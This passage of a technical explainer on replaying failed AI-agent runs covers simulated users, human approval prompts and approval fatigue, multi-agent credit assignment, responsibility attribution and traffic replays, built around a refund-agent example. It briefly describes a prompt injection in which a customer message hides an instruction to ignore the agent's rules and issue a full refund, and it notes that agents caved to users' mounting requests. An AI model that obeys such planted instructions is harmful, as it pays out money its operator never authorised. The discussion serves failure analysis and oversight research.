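The fourth step applies to the new policy search if the shop kept a copy of that day's index. If it did not, and the live search no longer returns the outdated page for the original query, the investigator can continue the run twice, once with the outdated page and once with the current one. The agent overpays only with the outdated page, so the replay shows that finding the current policy would have prevented the loss, but not whether a second search would have found it.

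## What the user would have said

When a replay changes what the agent says to a person, the investigator has to decide what that person would have replied. The investigator can restore a database and search it again, but can't return a person to their state of mind before they answered.

A replay normally keeps the opening request word for word, because the refund customer wrote it before the agent did anything, and a change in the agent's conduct could not have altered it. Every later message responds to something the agent said. When Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replay recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents in *SWE-WhatIf*, they give the new agent the original opening request and have a model write the later replies.

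Suppose the refund customer had ordered four items, and only a 90-euro lamp arrived broken. In the recorded run, the agent asked "Shall I refund 400?" and the customer said "yes". In the replay, the agent asks "Which items were damaged?" The recorded "yes" does not answer that question. If the agent takes it to mean all four, it will refund 400 euros again. The new question will then look useless, even though the customer might have said "just the lamp".

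| Treatment of the reply | What follows "Which items were damaged?" | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded reply | The customer says "yes" | Pulls the replay towards the original outcome |
| Simulate the customer | A model answers, perhaps "Just the lamp, here is a photo" | Makes the customer too clear and cooperative |
| Stop the replay | The investigator judges the question itself | Leaves out everything that depends on the answer |

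### Keeping the recorded replies

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a user's old replies can affect a new conversation. In its benchmark, a simulated user reacts to the model under test and reveals requirements over several turns. The researchers took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the model that had failed the user messages from the successful conversation. This turned 45.8 percent of the failures into passes. User messages from a failed conversation turned 54.2 percent of passes into failures. When a model got the user messages from its own earlier run, only 3.6 percent of the results changed, so chance explains little of the effect.

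These reversals don't show up in the averages. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 35.0 percent with frozen user messages and 36.5 percent with a user who reacted. But someone investigating a single failure needs the result for that case to be right, and reusing the user's replies from the failed run will probably make a repair look less effective than it is. The effect may be smaller when only one action changes, since these tests replaced the whole model.

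A more flexible method lets a simulator choose when to send each recorded message, but not edit it. Kim and colleagues tested such a simulator, SWE-Together, on 89 recorded sessions. In 96.1 percent of the replays, the simulated user at least once accepted the agent's work or told it to continue without giving direction, mostly because no recorded message fitted the new situation.

### Simulating the user

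To write new replies, a simulator needs to know what the user wanted and what would have made them object. Kim and colleagues have a model extract this from the recording. It lists each outcome the user sought, the criteria for accepting it, and the circumstances that led the user to raise or drop the request. After each turn by the new agent, the simulator takes three steps:

1. Judge the agent's work against these criteria and circumstances.
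2. Update which requests the user has made, dropped or could now make.
3. Write the next message in the user's style.

A programmer who complained about a premature code change would therefore complain again only if the new agent made the same mistake.

The researchers checked this by replaying each session with two agents. They told one to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. With a faithful simulator, the second agent should finish more of the work with fewer user messages. With their simulator, the second agent won 66.3 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators, it won 51 to 56 percent, which could be chance. *ConvApparel* (2026) calls this kind of check counterfactual validation, because it tests the simulator against a system unlike the one in the recordings.

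Even so, the simulated replies matched the real users' replies only moderately, with a similarity score of 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row. In about half the replays, the simulated user also asked for work that the real user had never requested.

The investigator should not tell the simulator how the recorded conversation ended. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, call the resulting error look-ahead bias. In their example, a shopping agent recommends two products equally often. Customers buy the first product 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, so half of the recorded conversations end in a purchase. Suppose a simulator picks an ending at that recorded rate and then writes messages to fit it. If a better agent always recommends the first product, the simulator will still produce purchases half the time,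 when the true rate would be 80 percent.

Similarly, describing the refund customer as "someone who ends up accepting 400 euros" would make the simulated customer depend on how the original agent behaved. The investigator can safely say that the customer ordered four items, received a broken lamp and wants their money back, because these facts were true before the conversation began. Tennenholtz and colleagues also allow a state, such as frustration, that the simulator updates at each turn based on what has happened so far.

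### How simulated users differ from people

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model simulates a customer with a written goal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages as the customer, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and push back less. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

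Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with a simulated user, but only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using the same five runs.

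The simulated customers also represented some groups of people more accurately than others. The average gap in success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent when only the model playing the customer changed. An investigator who relies on one simulator could mistake its effect on the results for the effect of a repair.

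Some simulated customers make mistakes. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, human reviewers found errors by the simulated user in 40 percent of retail conversations and 47 percent of airline ones. In 12 and 13 percent of conversations, respectively, these errors prevented the agent from completing the task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs.

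The people in the two τ-bench studies were acting out assigned goals, so they had less reason to give up than a real customer. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At selected points, a simulator read the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A model then classified that message and the real one. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. The simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely to be weighing up a purchase. For customers who did buy, the match was close. Telling the simulator it could lose interest mostly moved the error to the buyers.

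This bias could matter if the refund agent offers 100 euros instead of 400. A simulated customer may discuss the offer where a real one would complain or leave. The investigator should at least check that the simulated customer usually says "yes" to the original question. But even if it always does, that would not show how the real customer would have answered a different question.

### Stopping at the first changed reply

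The investigator can avoid inventing the user's reply by ending the replay after the agent's first new response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does this on a large scale. OpenAI's researchers cut real conversations off at a certain point and have a new model write only the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method predicted trends in errors correctly 92 percent of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

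In the refund case, a reviewer could judge whether "Which items were damaged?" was a better next step than "Shall I refund 400?", given what the agent knew. That may be enough to assess the agent's conduct, but it can't show whether the question would have prevented the overpayment, because the agent might have ignored the answer. In *TurnFlow*, Chen and colleagues describe models that at first recognised that a project was too large, but gave in as the user kept adding requests and produced a plan for it. A replay that stopped after the first sensible response would have missed that failure.

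If there are only a few plausible answers, the investigator can instead continue the run with each one, as with a missing search result. If the agent pays the right amount whether the customer says "just the lamp", says "all four" or doesn't answer, the investigator doesn't need to know what the customer would have done.

### Whether the user would still have clicked "allow"

Many agents ask a person for permission before a risky action. Suppose the payment tool shows a shop employee the request "Refund 400 euros", and the employee clicks "allow". The investigator wants to know what would have happened if the request had included "based on a policy page last updated three years ago". An investigator who keeps the recorded click in the replay assumes that this warning would not have changed the employee's decision.

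*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of such requests matters. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, and in half of these the action would have broken a restriction the user had set.

| What the approval request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent |
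| The exact details of the action | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent |

The difference between the last two versions could be chance, but the drop from the first to the last is large. People approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions with the short description and 29 of 120 with the consequence stated. As with the refund reviewer earlier, these rates only put limits on how many of the approvals already given would have changed. If the groups were comparable, stating the consequence would have turned at least 37 of the 66 approvals, or 56 percent, into refusals.

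In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) call this kind of share the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both occurred. The data are consistent with a share as high as 100 percent, but if a clearer warning never turns a refusal into an approval, the share is 56 percent, apart from sampling error.

That is an average, and the employee may differ from the average volunteer. The investigator would need to know whether this person was reading the requests, and whether an old policy page would have worried them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 percent refused a planted dangerous command. The refusal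 rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. These figures fit the idea that people stop reading the requests, though Anthropic published them to support replacing most such requests with an automated check.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead without review, so they saw no warning and better wording would have changed nothing. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so a clearer request might have helped.

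It helps to know how long the employee took to click, how many requests they had already handled that day, and whether they had ever refused one. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that time, fatigue and trust in the agent affected how closely people monitored it. If the employee is asked now, hindsight may bias their answer. Courts face the same problem when they ask whether someone would have heeded a warning. A better test is to mix both versions in with routine requests and show them to colleagues who don't know the outcome.

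### When the user's instruction was at fault

An investigator who suspects that the opening request contributed to the failure has to change it and rerun everything after it, including the agent's first search. Suppose the customer writes "please refund the broken lamp, 90 euros" in the rerun and the agent pays the right amount. The vague original request was then a but-for cause of the overpayment. If asking "Which items were damaged?" would also have prevented the overpayment, the agent's failure to ask was a but-for cause too, and the customer's vagueness does not excuse it if the agent could easily have asked.

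*TurnFlow* ran a similar test on scenarios that models consistently failed. When a single message contained all the user's facts and requirements, the models solved a substantial share of the scenarios, so receiving the information gradually had contributed to those failures. The benchmark still counts them against the models, which is reasonable because people often explain what they need a little at a time. An instruction excuses the agent more when a careful agent would have had no reason to question it.

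An agent may also catch a user's mistake more readily than its own, as the earlier experiment with relabelled claims suggests. In that experiment, from *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Chen, Su and colleagues inserted wrong claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into models' own reasoning and kept the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting them. They then asked the model to check its reasoning, in some versions after adding an identical copy of the claim labelled as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. The table shows how often the models explicitly corrected the claim in five of the twelve combinations of model and task.

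| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

At least one label significantly increased the correction rate in ten of the twelve combinations. Repetition alone does not explain this. For Qwen on arithmetic, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the correction rate by 7 percentage points, while the copy labelled as memory raised it by 53.

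The models' final answers changed much less, because they often recalculated correctly without mentioning the error. Most of the models are also old now, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected the claim every time, whatever its label. Instructions can matter as much as labels. When the researchers told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the share of wrong claims it adopted rose from 3.3 to 70 percent. A refund agent prompted to trust the policy search may also be slow to question an outdated page.

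An investigator who adds a message to a replay therefore changes who seems to be speaking as well as what is said. If the investigator inserts "check the date on that page" as a user message, as Anthropic did with reminders about scope in replays described later, the agent may respond partly because a user seems to have spoken. The placebo should then also contain a user message of similar length about something irrelevant.

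## How other agents would have acted

Unlike the customer, the reviewer in the refund case is an AI agent, so the investigator can send it the new message many times and count how often it gives each answer. Those counts show how this reviewer would have responded. For other questions, the investigator can keep the recorded verdict fixed, assume that the reviewer does its job, or assume the worst and ask whether the agent could have prevented the loss whatever the reviewer did.

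Suppose again that the reviewer rejects the fuller message in seven runs out of ten. Suppose also that the agent could have refused to pay more than 100 euros, whatever anyone replied. The table shows how often each change prevents the overpayment.

| Treatment of the reviewer | Fuller message | Refusing to pay over 100 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at "approved" | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| Responsive | 70 percent | 100 percent |
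| Idealised | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Worst case | 0 percent | 100 percent |

The first and last rows are the same because "approved" was already the worst verdict the reviewer could give. The refusal is the only option that works under every assumption, so it is the only one that was fully within the agent's control.

### Where freezing came from

Freezing other agents' actions is an old technique in multi-agent learning, where it solves a different problem. When many agents train on one shared reward, none of them can easily tell whether its own action helped. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* subtracts the reward that the team would have received with one agent's behaviour set to a fixed value and everyone else's unchanged. Much of the effect of the other agents then cancels out. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) writes this "difference reward" for agent i as

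D_i = R(s, a) − R(s, (a_−i, c_i)),

where s is the state, a is the set of all agents' actions, a_−i is the other agents' actions and c_i is a default action for agent i. If three robots move ten boxes, and would have moved eight with the second robot standing still, the second robot's difference reward is 2. The result depends on the default. If the robot's default were to block the aisle, the team might have moved only three boxes, and the same work would earn 7. An alternative, the aristocrat utility, avoids choosing a default by averaging over the actions that the agent's own policy might have picked.

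*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), which trained teams of units in the game StarCraft, combines these ideas in a method called COMA. It scores an action by

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(b) Q(s, (a_−i, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to agent i, π_i(b) is the probability that the agent picks b, and Q is a learned estimate of the reward still to come.

COMA's agents act at the same time, so none of them could have responded to the change within that step. COMA lets their later responses vary, because its Q-function estimates future reward with every agent following its current policy. An investigator who changes the message but keeps the reviewer's "approved" therefore holds more fixed than COMA does.

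*COSAC* (2026) studies agents that act in turn. Its test of a good training score is that the score must rise whenever changing one agent's action improves the team's result, with all other actions held fixed, including those of teammates who act later. That is a reasonable requirement for an incentive, but it doesn't predict what the teammates would have done.

### How much of an effect runs through other agents

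When a replay lets everyone respond to a changed action, the change can improve the outcome through the response it provokes without being a better decision. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, describe an AI that recommends a treatment and a clinician who may override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. Judged by the total effect, the AI's alternative recommendation would then look medically sound.

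Their later work on effect decomposition, which supplied the hospital case mentioned earlier, separates the two routes by comparing three outcomes:

- Y(old) is the recorded outcome.
- Y(new) is the outcome after the new action, when everything responds to it.
- Y(mixed) is the outcome after the original action, when all later agents nevertheless act as they would have after the new one.

With averages taken over the random terms that fit the record, the definitions are:

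- total counterfactual effect = E[Y(new)] − Y(old)
- total agent-specific effect = E[Y(mixed)] − Y(old)
- reverse state-specific effect = E[Y(mixed)] − E[Y(new)]

The total counterfactual effect equals the total agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect. The proof of this theorem takes one line, since E[Y(mixed)] appears in both terms and cancels.

In the hospital case, the treatment for sepsis failed, so Y(old) is 0. The new action replaces the mechanical ventilation that the AI had recommended with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which gives the 0.82 chance of success reported earlier. If the patient instead gets ventilation as recorded, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have after the vasopressors, the probability of success is about 0.374. This part of the effect, about 46 percent of the total, comes through their responses. The reverse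 state-specific effect is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446, and subtracting it adds the remaining 0.446, which comes through the patient's condition.

An investigator can run the same comparison on software agents. They replay the new action, let the other agents respond freely and save what each one does. Then they restore the same moment, take the original action and force the other agents to repeat their saved actions. For the refund, the second run contains the one-line message, a rejection and no payment. The loss disappears, so the fuller message prevents it entirely by changing how the other agents respond. In longer runs, the forced actions may refer to events that never happened in the second run, which makes that run as artificial as a frozen one.

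Measuring the effect once with the agents frozen and once with the state frozen, then adding the results, does not give the total effect whenever the two routes interact. In Pearl's example, the treatment works only with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when treated. The routes would also interact if the refund agent's new action set a 100-euro cap in the payment tool and the reviewer also refused the refund on seeing the cap.

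| Case | Only the state changes | Only the responses change | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and aspirin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Payment cap and refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The separate effects add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the total effect is 1 in both. The theorem avoids this mismatch because its first effect comes from changing the responses, and its second is what changing the state then adds. This order attributes the whole effect to the treatment in the aspirin case and to the reviewer in the payment case. Changing the state first would reverse both answers. The effects add up to the total in either order, so 0.374 and 0.446 are one valid split of the hospital case. An investigator who reports such figures should say which order produced them.

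Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that the separate effects did not add up to the total effect in a simulated delivery task. A language model planned the work, and two trained agents carried coloured objects across cells where the wrong colour risked a larger penalty. The researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to the green destination. They then replayed the task in two ways, neither of which resembled what would have happened. When they held the agents' actions fixed, the green object travelled the pink object's route. When they held the state fixed, the agent took the green object's route but incurred penalties as if it were carrying the pink object.

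Agents' separate effects do not sum to their combined effect either. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed sepsis treatments, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their combined effect by up to 95 percent. The researchers therefore divide the combined effect between the two using the Shapley value, a rule for sharing a total among contributors.

Holding the rest of a replay fixed can hide one agent's part in the outcome. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's advice and take over whenever the patient becomes critical. If the investigator changes the AI's recommendation but leaves the patient's condition as recorded, the clinician's decisions will never change. But a new treatment could change the patient's condition, and with it the clinician's next decision. *Agent-Specific Effects* therefore takes the clinician's actions from a run in which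 everything responds, and combines them with the AI's recorded actions only when it measures the outcome.

This measure assigns no share of the effect to agents that only send messages. In the delivery task, the planner received none because it could not change the environment directly, and the refund reviewer would receive none for the same reason. If the investigator changes the reviewer's verdict to "rejected" but keeps the paying agent's payment as it was, the shop still loses the money. The measure assigns the whole effect to the agent that stops paying, even though that agent stops because of the reviewer's verdict.

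The split can still inform judgments of blame. A clinician may be able to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI will respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in the sepsis case would then bear 73.5 percent of the blame for the action, a share that excludes the part that runs through the AI.

### Whether the agent could have prevented the outcome alone

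*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter test that doesn't require predicting what the other agents would have done. It counts an agent as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an accident involving Naumov's uncle. The uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so it would have hit the car whether or not its driver braked. If the uncle had driven on, there would have been no collision, whatever the lorry driver did. The uncle is therefore responsible and the lorry driver is not.

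Many people will find that verdict odd because the analysis includes only the choices the lorry driver had after the light turned yellow. If it also included the driver's earlier choice of following distance, the driver would be responsible too, because staying further back would have guaranteed safety. An investigator who applies this test to an agent's run has to decide how far back to look for choices.

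The test also ignores any harm the preventive action would have done. Refusing every refund counts as prevention, even if it is unfair to customers. Naumov and Tao hold an agent with incomplete information responsible only if it knew which strategy would work, so someone who picks the wrong one of two hidden straws is not responsible. This requirement does not excuse the refund agent, which could know that refusing every refund prevents overpayment even if it didn't know the cap.

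Whether the reviewer alone could have prevented the loss depends on the payment software. If the software blocks payments that lack approval, the reviewer could have stopped this one by rejecting it, and both agents are responsible. If the other agent can pay despite a rejection, the reviewer had no guaranteed way to stop the payment. An investigator can check this in the code without running either agent.

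A rule that requires two approvals can also leave nobody responsible. Jiang and Naumov discuss a prisoner who escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone. Likewise, if a refund needed both agents' agreement and both wrongly refused it, neither would be responsible. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see earlier moves, such gaps in responsibility disappear only if every possible course of events includes a point where one agent could have guaranteed either outcome.

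*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) replaces the guarantee with probabilities. For any group of agents, it holds the group's behaviour fixed and assumes that all other agents do their best to prevent the bad outcome. An agent's responsibility is how much adding it to the group raises the lowest achievable risk of that outcome, averaged over the orders in which the agents could join.

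Their example has two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If the first had braked, it would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. The lowest achievable risk of a crash is:

- 1 if both cars behave as they did
- 0.6 if only the first does and the second brakes
- 0.2 if only the second does and the first brakes
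- 0.12 if both brake, since both would have to slide

The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The two shares add up to 0.88, which leaves out the 0.12 that nobody could have avoided.

The next table applies both approaches to four cases. In the pollution case, fish die only if two factories both pollute a river, and both do.

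| Case | Could have guaranteed prevention | Responsibility under Mu and Najib's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | The uncle | Uncle 1, lorry driver 0 |
| Pollution | Both factories | 0.5 each |
| Clemency | Nobody | 0.5 each |
| Snowy junction | Neither car | 0.64 and 0.24 |

The probabilistic version fills the gaps in the last two rows by assuming that the other agents would have cooperated. So, like the idealised reviewer, it is better for judging responsibility than for making predictions.

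### When other drivers can keep to their recorded paths

Researchers who replay traffic face the same choices, with cars in place of messages. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has tested its cars with human operators who can take over. To find out whether a car would have crashed without the takeover, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used a rule with three steps:

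1. Simulate how the car's software would have driven on.
2. Check whether its path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace that recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.

For example, the operator might have taken over and kept going when the software would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crossing. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the real event, so in the replay that driver's recorded path runs into the slower simulated car. A real driver would probably have slowed down too.

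The rule is practical because the simulation covers only a few seconds, and people have few plausible responses in that time. The rule can miss the opposite error, where the recorded paths never crossed but a driver would have swerved away from the simulated car and hit something else.

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move began the conflict, and avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder and avoided 82 percent of the crashes, made 10 percent less severe and left 8 percent unchanged.

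The other driver never reacted in these simulations, even if the real one had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues call this conservative, because drivers often try to avoid an imminent crash. That is fair for the final seconds, but their method also fixes the decision that started the conflict. They acknowledge that someone may have turned across traffic because of how the other car was being driven, for instance above the speed limit, which Waymo's software would not do. They also adjusted the software's starting position so that the two vehicles would still meet. If the software had been driving that day, the vehicles might never have met, so the 82 percent measures how well it handles such a conflict once it arises, not how many of these people would have lived.

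In later work on the same crashes, Waymo also put a model of a human driver, called NIEON, in the responder's place. The replay keeps the Waymo car's driving until the conflict starts, and the model responds from there. The comparison therefore covers only the emergency reaction, not any benefit of more careful driving beforehand.

Replaying other drivers exactly as recorded can badly distort the result. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four driving systems in reconstructed scenes, once with recorded traffic and once with traffic that could brake for the tested car. With recorded traffic, 39 to 47 percent of runs ended in a collision. Most were not the tested car's fault, and nearly all of those were recorded cars hitting it from behind. Responsive traffic cut such collisions from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139,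 but that difference could be chance. Li and colleagues did not test whether their responsive traffic behaves like real drivers, but a recorded car that drives into a slowing vehicle is plainly unrealistic.

All three unchanged crashes in Waymo's study were also rear-end collisions, but in those cases it is easier to defend keeping the other car on its recorded path. The software behaved much like the original driver, in one case waiting at a red light, so the driver behind had little new to respond to. Keeping the recorded path is reasonable when the other road user could not have noticed the change or had no time to react, but usually not over longer periods or for a car following close behind.

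If the other agent is software, the investigator can check the message logs to see whether the change reached it. If even one sentence of its input has changed, the investigator should run that agent again, because a language model may respond differently to a small change in wording.

*DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately keeps other cars from responding to the driving system it trains, because it compares the system's path with a recorded expert's. If the other cars responded, the expert's path might no longer be the right one to follow. The same problem arises when an investigator scores a replay step by step against a reference solution, since a step that was correct in the original run may be wrong after another agent has changed its reply.

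### Agents that cannot be run again

The reviewer may belong to another company, or its owner may have withdrawn the model since the failure. A newer version is a risky substitute. Schwall and colleagues used the software that was driving at the time, because later versions had been improved using lessons from the same incidents. A company that expects to investigate failures should therefore keep old versions of its agents, with their prompts and settings.

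If the agent belongs to someone else, the investigator can ask the owner to run it on both messages in a test environment, so that it doesn't trigger a real payment. The investigator can also look at the agent's past decisions. Suppose the outside reviewer has received 20 messages with full order details and rejected 14 of them. That 70 percent rejection rate could be far higher than its rate for ordinary refunds if the agents that sent those messages gave full details only when a refund already looked doubtful.

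A stand-in model trained on the reviewer's past replies can look accurate and still be useless. If every past message was a one-line summary and the reviewer approved them all, a model that always approves will match the record perfectly. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of traffic models, which researchers often judge by how closely they reproduce recorded driving. The benchmark changes one car's path and tests whether the others react. Its 2,636 scenarios were chosen to require a reaction, and in 83 percent of them the changed car would collide with traffic that kept to its recorded path. A stand-in reviewer needs a similar test, with messages that differ from the usual ones.

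Stand-ins may also become less reliable the longer they run. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) notes that simulated road users can drift or become passive within six seconds. Its most robust training results came from an even mix of simulated and recorded road users. A stand-in for the reviewer is therefore easier to trust for a single verdict than for a long negotiation.

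Without the reviewer or a tested stand-in, the investigator cannot say how likely the fuller message was to prevent the loss. They can still show that refusing to pay more than 100 euros would have prevented it, because that would have worked whatever the reviewer decided.

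## Finding the decisive step when several errors combine

After replaying a failed run from several steps, an investigator has a success rate for each step and needs a rule for identifying the decisive step from those rates. Suppose the refund agent pays the right amount in eight of ten runs that start from the customer's request. Once the search has returned the outdated page, only the reviewer can still prevent the loss. The agent always sends the reviewer a one-line summary, which the reviewer rejects in three of ten runs.

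| Step in the failed run | Chance of a correct payment before the step | Chance after the step | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns the outdated page | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Agent writes a one-line summary | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reviewer approves | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Agent asks "Shall I refund 400?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search did the most damage, but the reviewer's approval was the last point when the run could still have gone well. Two published rules differ on which counts as the decisive step.

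### The last step where another draw helps

*Causal Agent Replay* measures the effect of redrawing a single action. Redrawing the search avoids the loss in 80 percent of runs, and redrawing the summary avoids it in 30 percent. These figures are in the "before" column because a replay that redraws a step starts from the state just before it.

The 30 percent effect measured for the summary is misleading, because every new summary is the same single line. The loss disappears in those runs because the reviewer's reply is also sampled again. Any step before that reply would show an effect at least this large here, even if it had nothing to do with the refund, so we can't locate the cause from the size of the effect.

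*Causal Agent Replay* instead selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which it calls the point of commitment. In the refund case, this is the reviewer's approval. The paper's own example is an agent that receives a customer message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and confirms it. The rule selects the decision, because the later call to the refund tool only carries it out. The method also found the correct step in a simulated three-step run where the middle step determined the outcome.

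The verdict also depends on the number of replays. If two of eight replays avoid the loss, the bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the eight results, includes zero because 10 percent of the resamples contain no success. With ten successes in 40 replays, the interval excludes zero. An investigator who runs only a few replays could therefore overlook the reviewer's approval and select the search as the decisive step, even though the run is the same.

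A placebo replay deals with the misleading effect more directly. If the investigator forces the original summary and re-runs the reviewer, the loss still disappears in 30 percent of runs, so this effect isn't due to the new summary. Subtracting the placebo rate gives the "drop" column of the table, provided the tools return the same results each time.

### The largest drop in the chance of success

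Shen and colleagues locate failures by these drops. Their prefix value is the probability that the same agent succeeds if it continues from a given history with its remaining budget of steps:

V(h_t) = P(success | history up to step t),

drop at step t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t).

The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in the chance of success, which is the search in the refund case. The drops in a failed run add up to the chance of success at the start, because the intermediate values cancel. Here 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the search accounts for 62.5 percent of the loss and the approval for 37.5 percent.

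The main study covered 47 failed runs by a coding agent, on tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. The researchers ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Where neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, they tested steps in between until they had narrowed the drop to a single step. They then raised the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32. Each run took 331 continuations on average, including about 55 to test steps that language models had blamed.

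Four models had read the same transcripts to find the first mistake in each. They named the decisive step in only 7 of their 188 answers. They found no mistake in 26, chose a step too early in 67, and chose one too late in 88.

The decisive step was often hard to recognise in a transcript. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, and in 81 percent of decisive steps the agent only read something. In one run, the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong class, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Edits made up 31 percent of the steps the models blamed but 6 percent of the decisive ones. An edit makes a wrong idea visible in the code, but the agent may have adopted the idea much earlier.

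The figure of 7 in 188 makes the models look worse than they are, because the step counted as correct is uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step 28 percent of the time and came within three steps 47 percent of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the loss was gradual and no single step accounted for half of it, so asking for one step made little sense. A fairer score is the share of the loss that occurred within one step of the model's answer. On that measure, the best models scored 16 percent and a randomly chosen step scored 4 percent.

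The direct test of the blamed steps is stronger evidence. As mentioned in the first section, the chance of success did not drop at about two thirds of them. But with 16 continuations on each side, even this test would miss a small effect, such as a real drop from 0.5 to 0.4, more than a quarter of the time.

Shen and colleagues also certify a point of no return, after which they are reasonably confident that the chance of success stays below 15 percent. This is similar to the point of commitment in *Causal Agent Replay*. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop, so the two rules will often lead to different steps on real runs. It is easier to establish because it requires only that success has become rare, and Shen and colleagues found one in all 47 runs.

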